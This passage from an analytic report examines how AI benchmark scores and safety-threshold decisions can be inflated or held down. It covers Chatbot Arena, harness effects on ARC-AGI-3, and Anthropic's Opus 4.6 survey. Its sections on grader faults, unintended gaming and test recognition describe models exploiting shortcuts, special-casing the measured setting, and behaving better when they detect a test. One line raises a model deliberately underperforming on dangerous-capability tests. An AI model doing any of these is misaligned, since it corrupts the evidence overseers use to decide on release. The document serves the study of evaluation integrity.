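| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Models already close to the top need fewer subjects to reach first place. On MMLU with average scores, 14 percent of the models could do so with five or fewer, though with only 22 models the margin of error runs from 0 to 32 percent. On BIG-Bench Hard the share was about 1 percent. The assumptions favour the developer, so real rigging would probably take more work than the table suggests. Using the average win rate to decide deployment also has a drawback, because it is a form of cohort norming and a model's score changes whenever someone adds a competitor to the list.

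A developer can raise a score by training on material that resembles the test questions, without using the questions themselves. Branford and Kraft mention a suspicion that companies do this for SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a request, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. The researchers trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from the Arena. As that share rose from 0 to 70 percent, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in the Arena's style, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The models improved little on other tasks, which suggests that most of the gain was specific to the test.

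LMArena, which runs the site, argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result isn't evidence about the Arena itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge. Singh and colleagues rely on a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena. That is high, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena data.

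Training on similar material breaks no rule, and if all developers did it equally, their models' ranking would mostly stay the same. Developers on the Arena couldn't do it equally because they had unequal access to the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI's received 20.4 percent, while a combined 29.7 percent went to 83 models whose parameters anyone can download. This is an example of the uneven gaming ability that Frankel and Kartik model, and giving every AI model the same preparation before the test would reduce that unevenness.

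### Publishing the best of many

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies tested many versions of a model on the Arena under anonymous labels and did not have to publish the results of the versions they dropped. Meta had 27 such versions there in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

Publishing the highest-scoring of several versions exploits luck in the same way as reporting the best of several runs, even when all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions each had a margin of error of plus or minus 21 points, the highest rating would be about 21 points too high on average. The ranking becomes less accurate when some companies enter more versions than others. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose among several versions, while the stronger family's developer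 entered only one.

To test this on the real site, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only its best score.

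The disagreement about the size of the effect is more serious. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and at about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Neither side is neutral, since most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

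New votes on the chosen version remove only the part of its advantage that came from luck. If the versions really differ, the developer also picks the one that best suits the Arena's voters, and that advantage remains. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because a benchmark should help people find the best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. A model that wins more votes deserves a higher rating if the rating measures voters' preferences, but not necessarily if readers treat it as a measure of general quality.

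LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025 version) lets every company test several versions of a model and treats a model's rating as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply to the criticism ignored the incentive companies have to enter dozens of versions when they may hide the weaker results.

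At a deployment gate, the effect of picking the best score from several versions depends largely on which version the developer releases. If the developer tests ten versions for honesty and releases the one that scores highest, the gate has worked as intended, except that part of the winning score is luck. Testing that version again on new questions would show how much.

### The software around the model

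The same model can get very different scores in different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published results from two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The score also varied with reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

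| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Someone reporting a single score could therefore choose one anywhere from 17.5 to 99.9 percent. In the standard harness, the score more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort. In the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered, and the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. A larger computing budget can't explain the adapter's advantage, because its best run cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 for the best standard run.

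OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, explains how such a gap arose with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of the record. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

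OpenAI argues that the official harness understated Sol's performance, because OpenAI's products run the model with both features on. The higher score isn't inflated by that standard. ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things: how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and how well a model does with its maker's own features. It also thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games without those features.

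Both positions are reasonable, which makes it hard to write a rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a public benchmark that doesn't decide deployment, but if it did, with a cutoff of 80 percent, Astra would have passed in one harness and failed in the other. Unless the rule specifies the harness, a developer can choose the one that gives the higher score without breaking the rule. For a rule about ordinary use, the sensible choice is probably the harness that customers will get.

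A better harness raises one model's scores, and it changes the ranking if competitors have to use the standard harness. Other companies besides OpenAI can build one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness by the chip maker Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from scoring 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

### Choosing which results to report

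OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score of 99.9 percent and said the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling. News reports then compared this score with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison. In the standard harness, Astra led Sol by 55 points, which is still a very large gap but smaller than the 92 points those reports implied.

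Some of OpenAI's figures also changed after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered results. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 to 2 percent and back to 4.2. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8 to 78 percent, then settled at 83. Most of the changes favoured Astra, though two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark went up.

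Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offers a more innocent explanation. He says scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, the harness and the grading are all still changing. He may well be right about the cause, but a company correcting figures in a hurry will probably check the disappointing ones more closely.

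Reporting only some true results usually breaks no rule, but it misleads readers who don't know what the company left out. Presenting results from several models as if they came from one is deceptive. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Either practice can distort both scores and rankings.

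A deployment rule limits this freedom only if it sets the test conditions in advance, and xAI's old rule for its biology and chemistry filters did not set them.

### Faults in the grader

Agent benchmarks give a model a multi-step task, such as repairing a program, along with files and tools. A grader, usually automated, then checks the result. Faults in the benchmark can let a model earn points without doing the task. For instance, the model may be able to find a published answer, or the grader may accept work it should reject.

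Faults that let a system score well without doing the tasks are common in agent benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (2026) describes an automated auditor called BenchJack, which found 219 such faults in ten popular benchmarks. On most of the ten, it obtained nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. BenchJack also repaired faults, and on four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent.

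BenchJack searched for faults, so its results show what a determined attacker could do, not how often ordinary scores are wrong. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability*. They audited the records of 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks for cases where a shortcut or a grading fault had earned the points. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, they found this in 331 of 494 successful runs, mostly because the model had located the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. On AutoLab, they found it in 24 of 36. The rate was at most 22 percent on the other benchmarks, and five sets of runs had no cases. Some samples consisted of runs that had already looked suspicious, so these rates don't describe the benchmarks as a whole.

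A language model classified the runs. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also classified, it caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and raised two false alarms, so the audit probably missed some cases.

Shao and colleagues measure inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. They could make this comparison in five cases, and the differences ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest was for Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. The largest came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. Of the other three, two came from the makers of another benchmark and one from the researchers' own experiment. The five cases show how large the inflation can be, but they are too few and too unusual to give a typical figure.

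Much of this isn't cheating in the ordinary sense. A test's rules may allow web searches, and no deception is involved when an empty submission receives full marks. But a developer that notices the fault and publishes the score anyway does violate the spirit of the test.

A shortcut distorts the ranking of models when one model uses it and another doesn't. On Frontier Science, however, the audit flagged 65 percent of the successful runs by GPT-5.5 and 70 percent of those by its competitor Kimi K2.6, with overlapping margins of error. The fault raised both models' scores without clearly favouring either. The audit covered research and development benchmarks, and nobody has published a comparable audit of the tests used to decide deployment.

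### Gaming that nobody intended

A developer can end up gaming a test just by keeping whatever scores best. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked three language models to speed up small programs for graphics chips. In each round, a model proposed a new version, and software measured its speed under a few settings, such as different data sizes. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. Nobody told the models to game the test, and the instructions required programs that would work for settings in general. After the last round, Gallego tested each winning program under a setting not used in the search.

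Of the 53 winners that had gained at least 5 percent in the test, 37 also did well under the new setting and 16 (30 percent) did not. Ten of the 16 were slower than the program the search had started from, two gave wrong results and four showed practically no gain. One winner was eight times as fast as the original in the test but 10 percent slower than the original under the new setting. The model had written a fast path for the case the test measured and neglected the others. Gallego considers two of the 16 failures harmless because the hardware was already at its limit under the new setting.

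The 30 percent figure also excludes some gaming. The instructions for three tasks disclosed the new setting by mistake, and four winners passed because they contained a special route for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the search, the special routes disappeared.

Gallego also works out how far such a search can inflate a score. With k rounds of feedback, each revealing only whether the new version beat the old one, and N test items, the possible inflation grows in proportion to

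√(k/N).

Four times as many rounds double it, and four times as many test items halve it.

AI companies do something similar when they compare ways of training a model by benchmark score and keep the winner. Gallego studied small programs, not trained models, so the 30 percent figure can't be used as an estimate for AI releases. The mechanism doesn't depend on developers' motives, so asking them whether they gamed a test won't reveal it. Scores rise with every round of comparison, and the ranking becomes less reliable if some companies have used the test far more often than others.

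### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. This matters most for minimum-score gates on honesty or safety, where the test is supposed to show how the model will behave with real users. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for its release in February 2026, it found signs that the model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when the model's outputs didn't mention this. When the company suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more frequent, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo would have needed more time to reach one.

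Anthropic's result has two possible explanations. The model may behave well partly because it treats the situation as a test, in which case its safety scores are inflated. Alternatively, checking for a test may be one way the model detects misuse. Suppressing that check would then make the model less cautious everywhere, and the original scores would be sound. A test that the model can't distinguish from real use would help decide between the two explanations, but such tests are hard to build.

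A model breaks no rule by recognising a test, and its developer may have done nothing to cause this. Training on scenarios that resemble the safety tests could make the problem worse, because the model might learn to behave well only in those scenarios. Test recognition first affects how high safety scores are, but it could also change how models rank. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, they will look safer relative to weaker models than they are.

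### Where scores have held up

A test can still rank systems reliably after years of tuning against it. ImageNet had given researchers plenty of opportunity for the unintended gaming that Gallego describes, yet the ranking of systems held up on the new tests that Recht and colleagues built. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which is a large drop but a similar one across systems, so two systems could change places only if their original scores were within three points of each other. The new photographs may also have been somewhat harder than the old ones, in which case part of the drop wasn't inflation.

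ImageNet was a favourable case because researchers could train on the same public photographs, and an image classifier can't search for the answers or exploit a faulty grader. Language models with tools can do both, and their developers have very unequal access to data.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in internal tests is the best evidence that a minimum-score gate can stop a release even when the developer controls the whole procedure. OpenAI ran the tests and set the passing standard itself, so it could have tried other versions, changed the harness or repeated the tests until the model passed. It may have tried some of this, but it still gave up the release. However, this is only one case. A model that passes such a gate on an inflated score looks like any other model that passed, so we can't infer from the releases that companies stop how many others they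 should have stopped.

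## How developers can stay below a threshold

When a model can be deployed only if its score stays below a threshold, the developer benefits from a low score. Raising a score usually takes work, but a developer can get a low one by putting little effort into the test. Outsiders will find it hard to distinguish such a test from a thorough one.

The evidence comes from real decisions about safeguards and releases rather than from leaderboards, and it is limited to a few cases, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. None of them proves that a developer held a score down on purpose, but they show how much room a developer has to stay below a threshold.

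### Weak tests and early versions

A developer can keep a model's score low by putting less effort into eliciting its abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a test in which the model speeds up kernels, the low-level routines that carry out an AI system's calculations on a chip. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take a human expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40. The model's best result was 190-fold in the company's standard harness and 427-fold in an experimental one. By those estimates, the standard harness showed the model doing less than 8 hours of expert work, while the experimental one showed it doing more than 40. Anthropic published both results, but a developer that wanted a low score could have chosen not to build the second harness.

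If a threshold doesn't fix the computing budget for a test, a developer can keep a model's score down by choosing a small one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run on successive models, in which a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

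If a threshold doesn't fix the number of runs, a developer has a better chance of staying below it by doing fewer. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it completes the whole attack even once, and its true success rate is 10 percent. The chance that it never succeeds is about 35 percent in ten runs and about half a percent in fifty.

Shortening a trial with human participants would be another easy way to make a model look safe. Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with Claude's help, and counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Fewer failures mean a more dangerous model. The experts averaged 8.4 failures when they had two days with Claude Opus 4, 6.6 when they had three days with Opus 4.6, and 5.6 when they had four days with Opus 4.5. Failures fell as the time allowed increased, but three trials are too few to separate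 the effect of time from that of the model, and Anthropic points out the difference in conditions.

A developer can also test an early version and release a later, more capable one. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training and used the highest score any version reached. Some versions did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. Some had no safety training, which matters because a model that refuses dangerous questions can score low even if it knows the answers. Picking the best of many versions makes a developer look better on Chatbot Arena, but it makes staying below a threshold harder.

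A model could also keep its own score down by deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities.

### Choosing the evidence and the rule

Developers usually have several kinds of evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they decide for themselves how much weight to give each. In biology, Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower bounds on each of six short computational tasks, and it beat human experts on another test. Anthropic still judged the model to be below its upper threshold for biological weapons, relying on the trials with experts and on attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from it. This was defensible, because Anterola and colleagues rate such expert trials as the evidence most relevant to the actual risk. But they add that the trials aren't standardised and that outsiders can't repeat them, so readers have no good way to tell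 whether a developer relied on the best evidence or the most convenient.

Developers can also stay below a threshold through how they interpret its wording. Anthropic's upper biological threshold covers models that "significantly help" capable teams to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 that many models already crossed this threshold if it was read literally. It concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed it, because the literal reading didn't match the risk the company had in mind, and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but it decided both what the threshold meant and whether its own model had crossed it.

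Finally, the developer can change the threshold. In earlier rounds of the virus trial, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important warning. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8, because it said this better reflected the obstacles people meet when they turn a protocol into laboratory work. The result was 6.6, above both figures, so the change didn't affect the decision. But a future model that brings the average down to 3 will no longer trigger the warning, as it would have under the old threshold.

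### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

The hardest decision about Opus 4.6 concerned a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company had built automated tests to rule this out. A low score would show that a model couldn't do parts of the job, but a high score would only mean that Anthropic needed to investigate further, since a model can be good at short tasks and still be unable to do the whole job.

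| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up kernels | 100-fold | 190-fold (best run, standard harness) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Improving a weaker model on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 (best run) |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 (best runs, two variants) |
| A set of small research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |
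| Forecasting, hard variant (error, so lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 (best run) |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% |

Anthropic concluded that most of these tests were saturated and could no longer rule anything out. This is different from gaming. Opus 4.6 scored high where a low score would have been convenient, most likely because it had become better at the work. It may not have earned every point, since it used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, but that kind of error makes a model look more dangerous. Anthropic still had to decide, and because the scores no longer helped, it had to choose other evidence.

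Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked whether better tools and a better harness could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five again and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It summarized the survey by saying that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

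There was a reason to follow up with the five, since several had given inconsistent answers, for example that the model could replace a researcher but couldn't manage a week-long task even with human help. But nobody followed up with the eleven who had given the convenient answer, so even honest corrections could move the result in only one direction. New York's rule on remarking exams had the same flaw.

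METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how Anthropic used this survey in a later report on the risks of its models. METR's most serious objections concern what the answers could show. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic would have recorded a unanimous result in favour of safety. METR recommends adding an option such as "less than 1 percent" or letting people write in any figure. It also doubts that staff can judge what a model they have hardly used could do with better tools, because its own trials with programmers showed that people are bad at estimating how AI affects their work.

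The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level at stake, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one of the five people it contacted again as a no, although that person had never directly answered the question.

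The choice of respondents probably mattered too. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Claude, while this one deliberately included people from other teams. Its respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by 152 percent on average, with a median of 100 percent, which was less than in the earlier surveys. Anthropic saw problems with both kinds of sample, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate and light users may not know what the model can do.

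METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests of the model and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 was automating any important field of research. Most of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide on the release, so a deployment gate has to work without it.

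METR also questioned the threshold itself. If AI systems did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only set the direction, progress could speed up enormously even though no researcher had been fully automated. A model could therefore stay below AI R&D-4 and still create the danger the threshold was meant to guard against.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had gamed the evaluation by putting strong pressure on the five, although it received only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it allowed publication and removed nothing. Anthropic also had little to gain by staying below AI R&D-4. Crossing that threshold would have required a certain level of security, which the company already had, and a written case that the model wouldn't cause harm by pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic wrote that case anyway, as a precaution, and METR (2026)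 reviewed it too. The company said its case that the model was below the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model.

On this evidence, carelessness and a wish for the convenient answer explain the survey's defects at least as well as a plan to deceive. This is only partly reassuring, because the same survey would have produced the same result for a more dangerous model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was alarmed that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey to go ahead once its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. In the second part of his review, he called the release correct but worried that a process in this condition would not reliably get the answer right for the next big model.

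### Three companies, three sets of thresholds

A developer's chance of staying below a threshold also depends on how it worded the threshold. Anterola and colleagues compared the policies that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had in place in spring 2026. The table summarizes the wording, using each company's lower threshold for biology.

| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
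| Hacking | No threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of relevant weaknesses. Critical: does this against many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| Biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
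| Automated AI research | Progress runs at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation | Progress accelerates substantially compared with the past | A generation's worth of improvement takes one fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI defines its hacking thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's High level without yet meeting Google DeepMind's threshold. A company whose threshold refers to harm has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do, and it can make cautious or convenient assumptions in each estimate.

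OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It classed the model as High for hacking, added safeguards and opened a programme of access for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, did at least as well on the simulated company network, and Anterola and colleagues argue that it met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the model triggered nothing under it.

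The comparison of the two models is uncertain. For GPT-5.5, Anterola and colleagues use a figure from OpenAI's system card, two complete attacks in ten runs. For Mythos Preview, they use six in ten from a later AISI evaluation, although AISI's April report had given three in ten. With so few runs, even two and six could differ by chance. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 3 to 56 percent for GPT-5.5 and about 26 to 88 percent for Mythos Preview. The institutional contrast doesn't depend on which model was better, since both completed the attack at least twice.

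Anthropic had not made Mythos Preview broadly available, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, so the missing threshold did not lead to a careless release. But outsiders had no published rule to check that decision against.

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum rule under which any model that completes the whole attack, with a fixed harness and a budget of 100 million tokens, should trigger stronger safeguards. They would also require the lower end of the margin of error to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result, but with their method a single success is enough to meet this requirement. Their proposal to fix the number of runs in advance helps more, because it stops a developer from ending the test early.

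On automated research, the companies' thresholds are closer than they look. If normal progress in a year is r, then a doubled rate adds an extra r over a year. OpenAI's fivefold rate, kept up for m months, adds

4r × m/12,

which also comes to r when m is 3. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest a common threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months, and try it out on Mythos Preview. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days. This is a rate of 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 in an earlier period, or 2.66 times as fast. The model stays well below the common threshold. It is above the factor of two in Anthropic's own wording, so there the answer would turn on whether the pace lasted for a year and whether automation had caused it.

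This works only if the earlier period stays fixed. If a company kept updating its baseline for normal progress, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline along with the scores, and the company might never see a break in the trend.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic changed its scaling policy 19 days after it released Opus 4.6. The old policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without the safeguards that its thresholds required, whatever its competitors did. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also changes a threshold, from a model that could replace an entry-level researcher to one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

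Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are as good. The second promise resembles cohort norming, since the standard Anthropic has to meet rises and falls with its competitors' safety measures.

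Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved much vaguer in practice than it expected. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low but can't show that it is high. Longer laboratory studies don't settle the question, because more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Second, the political climate favoured competitiveness over safety rules. Third, a single company may be unable to provide the safeguards that the higher levels called for. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that protection against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

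Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It said it had rejected the option of defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It thought this would have followed the policy's wording but defeated its purpose.

Critics argue that the new version is harder to check. Anterola and colleagues object that Anthropic promised to keep working out its position on hacking but dropped the category without doing so. They also note that the policy no longer names in advance which tests would show that a threshold has been crossed, so Anthropic makes that decision in the document that accompanies each release. In their view, if outsiders can't compare or audit thresholds, a company can weaken its rules while claiming commitments similar to everyone else's,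 which pressures competitors to follow.

The policy's list of changes partly supports the critics. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a rule that it would use 1 percent of computing power for elicitation, along with a sixfold safety margin, and let six months of improvements build up, instead of three, before it had to repeat its full assessment. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring those safeguards to withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, for instance that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. The list also contains new thresholds and reporting duties, so not every change loosened the policy. But most of the changes to testing used the company's judgement in place of a figure that outsiders could have checked.

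By May 2026 Anthropic was judging a new model partly by comparing it with an older one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance beyond the company's most capable one. This shortcut is sensible if Anthropic judged the more capable model correctly, but any mistake in that judgment carries over to every model it clears this way.

### Thresholds declared as a precaution

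Developers have also treated a model as having crossed a threshold when they could have used uncertainty to argue that it hadn't. In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer rule this out. Later that year OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High level in biology to GPT-5, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met that level.

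How much these decisions show about a company's good faith depends partly on how demanding the safeguards were. Anthropic said the safeguards for Opus 4 were feasible at a reasonable cost, but those for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement. It adopted the Opus 4 safeguards on uncertain evidence that they were needed, then rewrote the policy before the harder requirements applied. A company acting in good faith might do this, but so might one that takes precautions only while they are easy.

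OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is stronger evidence, because it came with a slower release and tighter internal security. The wording would have let OpenAI dispute whether the systems Astra broke into were "hardened" or whether there were "many" of them. However, OpenAI may also have gained from the rating, since a dangerous model is also impressive, and customers who want help with computer security could take the rating as a recommendation.

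## What norming to a fixed reference does to a score

Fixed-reference norming, which compares all scores with those of one unchanging group, is one proposed remedy for inflated scores. It can keep the scale constant, but on a single test it can't correct a ranking that gaming has distorted.

### The procedure

An evaluator gives the test to a reference group, stores the results and compares every later score with them. The comparison usually takes one of two forms. A percentile is the share of the reference group that scored lower. (By the convention that Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes, half of those with exactly the same score count as lower too.) A z-score is the distance from the reference group's average, measured in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely the group's scores spread:

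z = (score − reference mean) / reference standard deviation.

Many testing programmes then convert z-scores to a scale with more familiar numbers. On a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, for example, the reported score is 500 + 100z.

In the earlier example, unequal preparation gave the five candidates scores of 50, 75, 68, 72 and 85. If the reference group had a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the cutoff of 70 becomes a z-score of 1.0. This is the 84th percentile if the reference group's scores follow a bell curve, as the percentiles in the table assume.

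| True ability | Inflated score | z-score | Percentile | Score on the 500-point scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | −1.0 | 16 | 400 | Fails |
| 60 | 75 | 1.5 | 93 | 650 | Passes |
| 66 | 68 | 0.8 | 79 | 580 | Fails |
| 72 | 72 | 1.2 | 88 | 620 | Passes |
| 80 | 85 | 2.5 | 99 | 750 | Passes |

The same three candidates pass as before. The candidate with ability 60 is still ahead of the candidates with abilities 66 and 72.

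### New labels in the same order

The result would be the same with any other numbers, because the formula subtracts the same reference mean from every score and divides by the same positive standard deviation. A higher raw score therefore always gives a higher z-score, and every raw cutoff has an equivalent z-score cutoff that passes and fails the same candidates. Anyone who knows the reference mean and standard deviation can also convert a z-score back to a raw score, so the z-score adds no information about a candidate's ability beyond what the raw score and the reference results together provide.

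Norming doesn't change the result of Frankel and Kartik's model either. Dividing every score by a constant scales the variation from candidates' natural actions and the variation from gaming by the same factor, so each keeps its share of the total.

A normed score gives readers some context. A z-score of 1.2, for example, means the candidate scored well above the reference average. But readers can't tell from the score whether the candidate did so through ability or by memorising questions.

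Percentiles can lose information, because all candidates who score between the same two neighbours in the reference group get the same percentile. This hardly matters in the middle of a large group, but every candidate who beats the whole group is at the 100th percentile. If the best of forty reference models scored 80, later models scoring 81 and 99 would get the same percentile, though their z-scores would differ. In a field that improves quickly, most new systems may soon score above the entire reference group, and percentiles would then no longer separate them.

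### The premise of equal preparation

Readers tend to treat a normed score as a measure of ability and conclude, for example, that a candidate at the 84th percentile is more able than 84 percent of the reference group. This conclusion holds only if the candidate prepared for the test no more than the reference group did.

To see why, treat each score as ability plus the points gained through preparation. The z-score is then

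z = [(a − A) + (g − G)] / s.

Here, a is the candidate's ability, g is the candidate's gain from preparation, A and G are the reference group's averages of a and g, and s is the reference standard deviation. The z-score is a pure measure of relative ability only when g equals G.

Suppose the reference group took the test without preparing, but every later candidate takes a course that adds 10 points. A candidate whose ability equals the reference average now scores 70 instead of 60. The z-score is 1.0, so the candidate appears to be at the 84th percentile and passes. An evaluator who sees only the normed scores can't detect the inflation, because a more able group that hadn't taken the course could have produced the same scores.

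Equal preparation on average isn't enough to correct individual results, for the same reason that subtracting the average gain didn't correct the five candidates' scores.

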